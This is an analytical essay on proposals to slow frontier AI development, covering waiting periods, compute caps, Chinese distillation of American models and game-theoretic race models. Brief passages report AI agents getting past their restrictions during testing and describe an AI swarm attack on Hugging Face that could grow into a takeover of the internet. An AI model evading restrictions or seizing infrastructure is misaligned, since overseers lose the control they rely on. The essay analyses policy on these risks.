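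The gap also misleads governments. Officials who judge American progress by the models on sale will underestimate it, and they may prepare too late for cyberattacks or job losses. Chinese officials may instead assume that American laboratories have much stronger unreleased models than they do, which would give China a reason to hurry.

Amodei's proposals for legislation would address part of this. As Parekh summarises them, companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when training or internal use begins, and government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Even just requiring companies to tell a government agency when they start using such a model would help. Under that rule, the US government would have been told about Mythos in February, and foreign competitors would gain almost nothing if the agency kept the details secret.

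## Limits on the pace of development

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, without necessarily stopping. It delays the signatories' next model, whereas a company that only holds back a release can still build its next model on schedule. A foreign developer that carries on as before gains whatever time the signatories lose.

### Amodei's speed limit

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He also fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. A pause made little sense to him in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently,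 and researchers would have had little to study. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who can also check whether it keeps a promise to slow down. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

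Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes code for filtering training data, as it has for years. At the other, a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. In November, he proposed a legal waiting period to draw a line between the two. Under the proposal, quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

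The company could still train the new model, and its researchers could keep working with older ones. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it keeps the loop of AI improving AI from running out of control and gives people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Parekh notes that Amodei calls this and the company's other voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The postponement of pretraining from November to January is a separate measure. According to Freedom Bunker, no safety or security incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January.

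Neither measure is a pause, which Amodei still considers "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's two measures. Tech Trenches points out that the company alone decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. An embedded evaluator could see what the new model was doing during the wait, but would often have to judge an experiment's purpose. A better method of monitoring agents, for example, might make the next model both safer and more useful.

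### The AI Futures Project's menu

Some proposals go much further. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four kinds of rules for American companies.

A temporary halt would stop all improvement of frontier models, including those a company keeps to itself. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, and a company could stockpile training data in advance. The group sees a halt as a stopgap until the government has a rule under which training can resume.

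A company could instead keep training with much less computing power. In the group's example, at least 70% of its computing power goes to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so a company that used the 25% to improve its models would pay for the work and share the benefit with all its competitors. Inspectors therefore wouldn't have to decide whether each experiment is really about safety. The group would start with a 5% minimum for safety and raise it once the arrangement worked.

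Publishing the safety work can shrink a lead, since laboratories in Beijing can read the results too. The group assumes that this work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of computing power on them directly. It would let companies withhold some code, such as any that reveals a model's architecture, but it wants auditors to ensure that every capability advance is disclosed. Publication is one of the few pacing terms that add both to K, the progress that disclosure gives to outsiders, and to D, the signatories' own delay.

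Auditors with extensive internal access would check the shares. They would need to watch for training disguised as customer service. For instance, a company could let an outside firm use its model to generate training data, then buy that data. The group would therefore forbid signatories to buy AI-generated data or to train on what their customers do.

By November the idea had become more specific. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and use no more than 15% of that power for capability research. The paper's example company now uses 64%. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a log that records each job, the chip-hours it used and details such as the user and the model. They accept that companies with a strong motive to cheat could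 get around the basic version. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company could claim 15% and use 21%.

The AI Futures Project's alternative to minimum shares is a longer version of Amodei's wait. Companies could use a model in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor would review what newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group expects this rule to allow faster progress than minimum shares would while models are weaker, and slower progress as they become stronger. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much should have little objection, because if they are right, the rule would barely slow companies down.

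The public would also get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it. The group likes this because society would have more time to prepare. But if the rule binds only the model's developer, a foreign laboratory with a customer account could use the model in its own research nine months before the developer could. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes waits that apply only inside the company from those that also apply to its customers. The wider version closes this gap in principle, but a company would struggle to enforce it against customers who use resellers to hide their identity.

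The last option caps risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and the government might require each company to stay below 1% a month. In the group's example, this lowers the total risk from 75% at full speed to about 40% while America stays ahead of China. A company with a strong safety case could move quickly, and one whose models misbehaved would have to stop and fix them. The delay would be hard to predict because it would depend on the assessors' judgments. The group is now less keen on relying on safety cases, at least for the time being. It published a post against that approach before Amodei's November essay, whose capability thresholds are a similar idea.

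### What a wait really costs

A three-month wait doesn't make the next model three months late, because researchers keep working with the model they already have. Call the length of the wait W and the speed of research during the wait r, as a share of the speed possible with the new model. The delay is then:

**D = W(1 − r)**

If research with the older model runs at 80% of the speed it would with the newer one, a three-month wait sets research back by 3 × 0.2, or 0.6 months. The 80% is an illustrative assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The last column below starts with a nine-month lead and applies a three-month wait to each of six successive models, while outsiders continue as before.

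| Research speed with the older model (assumed) | Cost of one 14-day wait | Cost of one three-month wait | Lead left after six three-month waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.7 days | 0.15 months | 8.1 months |
| 80% | 2.8 days | 0.6 months | 5.4 months |
| 60% | 5.6 days | 1.2 months | 1.8 months |
| 50% | 7 days | 1.5 months | 0 |
| 20% | 11.2 days | 2.4 months | −5.4 months |

Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, also imagines six more generations of models. He multiplies six by 14 days and concludes that Anthropic's rule would give humanity at most 84 more days. This is an upper limit because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. If progress continued at 80% of its normal pace, the same six waits would delay Anthropic by about 17 days.

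METR's November report on Anthropic gives a rough idea of how low r could be today. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises the report as saying that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. According to Freedom Bunker, METR estimated that perhaps 80% of this speed-up comes from AI doing AI research (this figure is unrelated to the 80% assumed above). If the speed of research has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without that help, the speed would be 1.2, or 60% of today's.

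A three-month wait denies researchers only the newest model, so they keep nearly all the help they had before. The share of their normal pace that they keep, r, should therefore be above 60% for now, which means the wait should delay them by less than 1.2 months. The same calculation gives a minimum r of about 82% at the bottom of METR's range and 47% at the top. Outsiders can't check these figures very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

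*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a second estimate, from the AI Futures Project's computer model, of how much later AI would reach two milestones. The projections assume that the wait starts in January 2027. For the legal version, they also assume that it covers every small improvement, which is generous because Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models.

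| Length of the wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians of wide ranges, and they come from people who want a much longer slowdown. But Amodei's proposal doesn't look unusually burdensome based on them. In this projection, a series of 90-day waits delays the later milestone by at most five months, although the waits would total much more than that.

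By this method, postponing Anthropic's training run shortens the lead even less. In Lifland's model, delaying pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. Researchers keep developing new methods in the meantime and can use them in the run that starts in January. Customers may still receive the model several weeks later, but it should be better than the one they would otherwise have received. If the model's estimate is right, the calculation at the start, which subtracted 1.5 months from the lead for a delay of this length, exaggerated the loss at least fourteenfold.

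Amodei nevertheless calls the six weeks "very substantial", and in calendar terms he is right, since a rival can sell a better model during that time. Lifland's method is more useful for judging the national lead because it measures when a given level of ability arrives. By his estimate, the choice of term also matters far more than its length in weeks. He expects the 14-day wait, if it applied to every new model while AI took over AI research, to slow progress more than a single six-week postponement.

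### How the loss builds up

Most terms in a safety agreement impose a one-time burden on the signatories or take a small, steady share of their budget. A legally required wait, however, applies again to every significantly stronger model. If research ran at the assumed 80% of its normal pace during these waits, releasing four such models a year would set signatories back 2.4 months a year. A nine-month lead would then last less than four years if outside competitors faced no delay. If research ran at 60%, the lead would last less than two years.

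If a company finished a new model every 45 days and had to wait 90 days to use each one, the waits would overlap rather than add up, and its researchers would always be working two models behind. The harm to the company would depend on how much worse those older models were. A company could also try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counts as significant. To prevent this, the agency would need to compare each model with one from several months earlier as well as with the previous one.

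The larger danger is that r falls as AI takes over more of the research. Human researchers with a slightly outdated assistant can still do good work, but if AI did all the research, an older model might be far slower than a new one, or unable to do the work at all.

A waiting period that applies only to American laboratories could quickly erase their lead. Suppose that American and Chinese laboratories can each build a successor model in one month without human help, and that the Americans are three generations ahead but must wait three months before using each new model. If their older models work at 80% of the speed of new ones, the Chinese laboratories gain a fifth of a generation each month and draw level after 15 months. If only the newest model can do the work, the Americans need four months for each generation. The Chinese laboratories build four generations in that time and draw level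 after four months.

The example assumes that both sides have equally good chips in equal numbers, which understates the American advantage. It also assumes that the Chinese laboratories have full automation from the start, and the American lead would last longer until they reached that stage. Still, a wait that sets the American laboratories back a few weeks at today's research speeds could erase most of their lead at the point where Amodei most wants the wait to apply. He would say that the wait is meant to slow down a research loop that fast, but it would slow only the American one.

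Minimum shares of computing power use up a country's lead early. The AI Futures Project says that a fixed share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. It would rather have that time later, when a mistake would be more dangerous and capable AI could help with safety research. A country that used six months of its lead early would have less left for that period. elifland and romeo think caps on computing power are about as good as waits or slightly better. They think the best policy would combine the two, because a cap slows progress at once and a wait does more in the long run. The combination would also weaken the signatories' position abroad the most.

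### A company that waits alone

A company that slows its own development loses ground first to its domestic rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that each week a company holds back, a rival can release something better and attract customers, investors and the best researchers. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", and Anthropic's rules don't stop Google from using that self-improvement.

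Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of Google and applies a three-month wait alone, at the assumed 80%. It loses 0.6 months with each model and falls behind with the fourth. Google then has the best American model, which arrives two months later than Anthropic's would have without any wait. Anthropic can keep falling further behind, but the United States loses no more than those two months. If Google is as careful with its models as Anthropic, the country may lose nothing else.

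A law reverses this, because if every American laboratory has to wait, Anthropic keeps most of its position at home but the country can lose far more than two months. That explains why Anthropic adopted 14 days alone and asks for 60 to 90 only as a legal duty for everyone. The request also exposes Anthropic to criticism. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a company that makes AI video tools, fears that rules of this kind let established companies write them and keep others out. According to Parekh's summary, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares small developers as long as they stay small.

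Competition law treats pacing differently from most other coordination. A common safety test gives customers more information, but an agreement among companies to improve their products more slowly is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent, whatever their reasons. Amodei could promise embedded evaluators on his own, whereas a joint slowdown may need the government's help. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used the word "cartel" when he told laboratories to police themselves instead. A statute avoids much of the problem, since companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another.

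### Whether the lead survives

In his September essay, Amodei promises that progress "will still seem fast". He writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Companies could plausibly keep their commercial advantage if all the American ones slowed down together. Whether the United States would keep its lead depends on how long that lead is and how much development must slow for the safety work.

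Lifland's projections mostly support the 60-to-90-day proposal. If the Americans start with a nine-month lead and Chinese laboratories carry on as before, the Americans would still be seven months ahead when AI fully automates AI research, and four to five and a half months ahead when it can do nearly all white-collar work. If they start with a four-month lead, they would be two months ahead at the first milestone and somewhere between half a month ahead and one month behind at the second.

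Amodei hopes a slowdown would provide an extra year or two, which he says would make a real difference, but he puts the usual limit of the American lead at six to 12 months. American laboratories therefore probably can't slow down by that much and keep their lead unless Chinese laboratories slow down as well.

Larsen and Dean estimate that their proposed 15% cap, if imposed from January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research) by a year. If outsiders lost no time, a nine-month American lead would become a three-month deficit. The Americans would stay ahead only if outsiders were also delayed by more than three months. The AI Futures Project thinks they would be, because Chinese laboratories copy American models and methods. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if American companies halted completely.

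ChinaTalk is fairly optimistic about limits of this kind and expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead but not all of it. Each step up in capability requires multiplying the amount of computing power, so a company that gives up half its computing power loses one doubling rather than half its progress. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that a doubling equals a little over three months of progress. Going from 64% to 15% is slightly more than two halvings, so it would shorten the lead by about seven months, which is most of a nine-month lead. The lead would then settle at its new level instead of shrinking indefinitely.

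Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the main American advantage is computing power, which is missed when the lead is counted in months. By his estimate, the United States has nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American laboratory could therefore work at a little over half speed and still keep up, and use the computing power it saved for safety work or customers. The United States could also run far more AI workers than China even if both had equally capable models.

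America's advantage in computing power is a good reason to think that a lost lead need not become a permanent Chinese one, but a less convincing reason to think the lead won't shrink. American laboratories already have that advantage, yet Chinese ones have stayed only about seven months behind on average, helped by what they learn from the Americans. American laboratories therefore need some of their speed advantage just to maintain their lead. If limits on the pace of development use up the rest, the gap starts to close.

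Parrack also lists ways in which his argument could fail. China might pool its computing power while American companies couldn't, perhaps because competition law prevented it. On his figures, four Chinese laboratories of equal size would together have slightly more computing power than the leading American one. Export controls might fail, which would shrink the nine-to-one advantage. Or the United States might misjudge the gap and lose its lead by accident.

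However, he argues that pacing may slow development little or not at all, because rushing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. At the assumed 80%, one three-month wait loses 18 days, so preventing a single stoppage of that length would make up for it. Nobody has shown that a wait would prevent such stoppages, though. OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions during testing and training, and Amodei's proposal allows testing and training to continue. The extra time would help only if companies used it to find the fault.

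thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China could go on to push the frontier far forward itself. Catching up by following someone else is easier than going first. That weakens the case against a moderate delay, but it offers little protection once AI can do the research, because a laboratory that had copied its way to that point might no longer need anyone to follow.

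Lifland doubts that the United States could slow down alone for long enough without falling behind. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the whole American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

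## Whether outsiders slow down when the leaders do

When American laboratories slow down, they lose only the part of their lead that Chinese laboratories don't lose too. The dependence share, s, therefore decides how long a slowdown they can afford. If disclosure gives nothing away, a leader that starts L months ahead is still ahead after a delay of D months when:

**s > 1 − L/D**

If the leaders delay by one year, they stay ahead only if outsiders share a large enough fraction of that delay, s. With a starting lead of nine months, s must be above 0.25, and with a lead of four months, it must be above 0.67.

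### The case that China would slow down too

The AI Futures Project expects a purely American slowdown to hold China back, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. It puts the present American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted. China would lose the rest of that year's normal progress, so s would be between a third and two-thirds. The 0.5 in earlier examples is in the middle of that range. But the estimate of a year is the group's judgement, not a measurement.

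The group also argues that American companies are far from able to stop a determined foreign government from stealing their technology, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might have it almost as soon as they do. If they slowed development and quickly improved their security, they might have a larger lead when it matters most.

*America First*, an essay of August 2026, asks whether the United States could slow AI progress without a treaty. People who warn that China would overtake a slower America sometimes also claim that Chinese laboratories advance by copying American models. If Chinese laboratories do depend on copying, the warning is doubtful, because copying lets a laboratory keep up with the leader but not pass it. The essay adds that American companies could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much, which would preserve their lead. This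 approach would leave the dangers of internal models in place.

The essay describes its argument as speculation without much empirical grounding. Its evidence is mostly social media posts. One is a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of what went into Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the essay doesn't establish how confident he was in that estimate.

### How distillation works

Most of these arguments rest on distillation, which means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). It is an ordinary technique. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. The disputed kind uses another company's model without permission, in roughly four steps:

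1. The laboratory gets access to the teacher as a customer. Anthropic doesn't sell to China, so a Chinese laboratory has to go through resellers who run large numbers of accounts.
2. It sends the teacher a great many prompts aimed at the skills it wants, such as writing code.
3. It keeps the answers, and sometimes an account of the reasoning behind them. It can also ask the teacher to grade the student's work or to write practice tasks.
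4. It trains its own model on this material, usually as one stage of a longer process.

Distillation lets a laboratory shorten or skip some of the work of building its own model. It can't copy a whole model, because the student model never receives the teacher's weights.

The most detailed public accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It alleges that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model.

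| Company | Alleged exchanges | What it was allegedly after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that Chinese censors would accept |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It has a commercial interest because the accused companies are its competitors. It also campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports, and argues in the same post that the findings strengthen the case for them. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had responded publicly or answered requests for comment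 by publication.

The American government has since made similar accusations. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on this copying. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic accused, and lists the American models each one targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

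According to Anthropic, MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model. If this is accurate, at least one Chinese laboratory wanted the newest American model badly enough to change its plans in a day. Delaying that release would then have set MiniMax back, though the speed of the switch doesn't show by how much.

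### How much Chinese models owe to American ones

The three agencies and Toner give different impressions of how important distillation is. In an advisory quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Toner, who leads a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, agrees that there is strong evidence of distillation. But she told the Senate in April that public information doesn't show how significant it is, and that it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind. The two statements are partly about different things, since a company can build its strategy around copying and still owe most of its results to its own engineers.

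The volume of copied text doesn't settle the question either. The advisory speaks of billions of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, while frontier training sets contain trillions of words. Ten billion tokens would be 0.1% of a training set of ten trillion. But text chosen to teach a particular skill can be worth far more than its volume suggests, especially late in training. The number of exchanges is no better as a guide. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of those Anthropic counted, and it makes some of the strongest Chinese models. (It may have copied more from other American companies, or from Anthropic without being caught.)

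Distillation is also only one part of s. Toner lists other ways in which American work reaches competitors:

- In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how it develops its models.
- In January 2026, a Chinese national, Linwei Ding, was found guilty of taking confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips.
- In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories.

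If American labs discovered less, intruders and departing staff would have less to take, so s could be substantial even if distillation were a minor factor.

The closest thing to an estimate of copying's total effect comes from the Institute for Progress. The American lead is six or seven months shorter than the country's computing power should produce, and the institute thinks copying accounts for most of that shortfall. It infers this because its calculation can't otherwise explain the shortfall. If Chinese engineers use their chips better than the institute assumes, that explains some of the shortfall instead.

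*America First* calls for measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public abilities of American models. GLM-5.3 offers a small test. It nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, a skill Chinese laboratories could hardly have copied. In this one area, denying access seems to have delayed competitors by months at most.

### The case that China would carry on

Chinese laboratories do a good deal of original research. Toner calls their scientists "genuinely innovative" and warns Congress against policies that assume they only steal. *America First* says they pioneered several techniques now central to American models, though the opposite conclusion would help its case. Even Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which attributes the close race to distillation and evasion of chip controls, credits them with world-class talent.

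By most American accounts, Chinese companies lack resources. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April that they don't have the capital markets, the ability to attract foreign talent or the chips to compete directly with American developers. A growing supply of Chinese chips would weaken this argument. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. At those ratios, Huawei's output would still grow by half if Nvidia's tripled, but the falling share suggests that Chinese chips won't replace American ones soon.

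For now, many Chinese laboratories train on American chips, some smuggled and some rented in Southeast Asia. This dependence adds nothing to s, because a chip in a Malaysian data centre works just as well when a laboratory in San Francisco stops training. Pacing can deprive China only of new American discoveries.

Even there, the effect would arrive late. On the first day of an American halt, Chinese laboratories could still learn from every model already on the market, and a laboratory seven months behind has plenty left to learn. Their progress would slow only as they used up that stock. A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that half of China's normal speed comes from its own work, that the other half comes from copying, and that the copied half shrinks in proportion to the gap. With a usual gap of nine months, and normal speed counted as 1:

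**Chinese speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × (present gap ÷ 9)**

| Length of an American halt | Chinese progress meanwhile | Lead left | Share of the delay that China also suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.4 months | 7.6 months | 4% |
| 3 months | 2.8 months | 6.2 months | 8% |
| 6 months | 5.1 months | 3.9 months | 15% |
| 12 months | 8.8 months | 0.2 months | 27% |

The last column is s, which the earlier formula treated as fixed. Although half of China's speed comes from copying in this example, China loses almost nothing when the leaders halt for six weeks. For short delays, Amodei's assumption that s is zero is therefore nearly right, and the examples with s at 0.5 understated how much ground the leaders would lose.

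When the halt ends, the Americans resume at full speed while China still has less to copy than usual, so their lead widens again and they regain about half of the lost ground within a year or so. If they instead ran permanently at three-quarters of their normal speed, their lead would shrink and settle at four and a half months, and at half speed it would eventually vanish. The outcome of a long slowdown depends mainly on how fast Chinese laboratories could progress with nothing to copy.

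Nobody has measured that speed, and the 50% is a made-up figure. The AI Futures Project's estimate roughly requires a six-month lead to last through a year's halt. Under the equation, the Chinese speed without copying would have to be about 20% for that to happen. That seems low for laboratories that are reportedly so talented, although their shortage of chips makes it conceivable. The speed would also rise if Chinese laboratories' own AI began doing the research.

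Amodei wants American companies to slow down and also wants to stop distillation, which may be what makes China slow down with them. Aditya Sinha, in an opinion piece for The New Indian Express, complains that the September essay never resolves the tension between slowing down and widening the lead. In the example above, the two aims conflict little. If copying stopped completely, the pace of Chinese laboratories would no longer depend on the Americans, but it would fall to half speed at once, and the Americans would extend their lead whenever they went faster than that.

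### The Trump administration's position

The administration rejects even a small loss of ground. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". According to Republic World's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, he accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and said unnamed "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen". By the next day, according to the headline of The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026), he was describing such attempts as part of a "sick conspiracy".

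Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gone further at an event in Washington on 8 September, saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" and that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* suggests he was talking partly to Americans who object to data centres near their homes, which may have influenced his wording. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

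But Bessent also told a House committee that month that Chinese models "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. *America First* describes this combination of claims as puzzling. If Chinese models owed most of their progress to American ones, a US pause could slow China down even if China refused to pause. Bessent can hold both views only if he thinks China copies enough to stay close but could also finish the race alone. That is possible, though he hasn't argued for it.

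His November speech on the dialogue with Beijing was milder in tone but not much different in substance. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue comes "without a commitment to slow AI development".

Some Chinese commentators describe the contest in similar terms. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, accused Washington of turning AI into a weapon and said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He contrasted American secrecy with China's open-source models. A government that thought this way would be unlikely to slow down because America did, particularly if America also tightened chip controls. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful and thinks China might follow because it also wants AI development to be safe.

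Critics usually reply that Trump and Bessent assume the first country to reach some level of AI wins permanently. If that is true, a single month could decide everything. Otherwise, the harm from losing a month has to be weighed against the benefits of the delay. Anthropic wants a long American lead, but it objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic expects a continuing contest. There are some grounds for the administration's assumption, since a small lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research, and Anthropic itself thinks that an advantage in computing power compounds.

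### A race between two states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues work out when a decisive prize makes racing rational. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed. It comes from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything).

Two states each decide whether to race or to pause. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of what it has built. A state that pauses takes no such risk. Despite the name, it can still win, so a pause here is closer to slow and careful development than to a ban. The payoffs to each state are:

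| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It wins safely | 1 |
| Its rival wins safely | 1 − W |
| Either side loses control | −C |

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). C is the harm from losing control, which both states suffer and which can be greater than the value of winning. The other two inputs, the capability gap and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, together determine each state's chance of winning.

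A state will join a rival's pause if C is high enough. The condition is:

**C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1**

Here q is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. B, the head start that racing gives over a rival that pauses, is 0.15 divided by the uncertainty. With W at 1 and the uncertainty at 0.1, the paper's low setting, B is 1.5 and the condition becomes C ≥ 5.2q − 1. A state will pause while its rival races only if C ≥ 19.7q − 1, which is much harder to meet.

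These conditions produce four outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. The ranges of C below follow from their formulas, first for two equal states and then for a leader that would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| World | What happens | Equal states | Leader with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.0 |
| Trust | Both pause if each trusts the other to; otherwise both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Doesn't occur |
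| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Doesn't occur | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

Critics of pacing fear subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 5%, because a catastrophe now requires the laggard to win and then lose control. But it also raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The leader accepts this trade if it fears catastrophe enough. The laggard races because it would probably lose otherwise.

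Sinha calls Amodei's essay a "Subversion document" because the essay assumes that China won't stop and proposes chip controls to close the opening. He points out that in the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, rather than when it has fewer chips. The formula supports this and suggests that chip controls could even make matters worse, because a wider gap increases the laggard's q, so it needs a higher C before it will pause.

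He also observes that Trump's and Bessent's remarks set W to its maximum. That alone doesn't make racing the right choice, because every figure in the table already assumes W = 1, and both states still pause if C is high enough. The administration's case for racing also requires C to be low. Trump implies that it is when he says the dangers won't happen. Bessent's "no day after tomorrow," taken literally, makes defeat as bad as extinction, which in the model means that C is zero. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be terrible but survivable, and that losing control might not be, has no reason to accept a C of zero.

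Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see C as higher, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, but whether the laggard pauses depends on opinion in Beijing, which the paper barely covers. The 15% is also weakly supported. It is the paper's own choice, not a survey median as Sinha describes it, and it is based on surveys in which median estimates for extinction alone are often around 5%.

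The paper lists its main simplifications. There are only two states, and each chooses once, though real governments could watch each other and change course. Neither can choose to continue while doing more safety work, which is what most pacing proposals recommend. Both know the size of the gap and agree about C. Domestic politics plays no part, and the race ends as soon as one side succeeds.

The model also leaves out the laggard's dependence on the leader, because it fixes the gap in advance and doesn't let the laggard learn from the leader. Adding this dependence would make a pause easier. If the leader's pause slowed the laggard enough to halve the head start, B would fall from 1.5 to 0.75. The laggard would then join the pause at a C of 2.2 instead of 3.7, and the leader would be willing to pause at any C, even alone. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it assumes a dependence that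 nobody has yet measured.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment on how human players behave as the gap between them changes. In each round, two players each choose between safe development, which moves them one step, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds, and after that each further round has a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever has gone further wins a prize, but a winner who often chose the unsafe option may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task.

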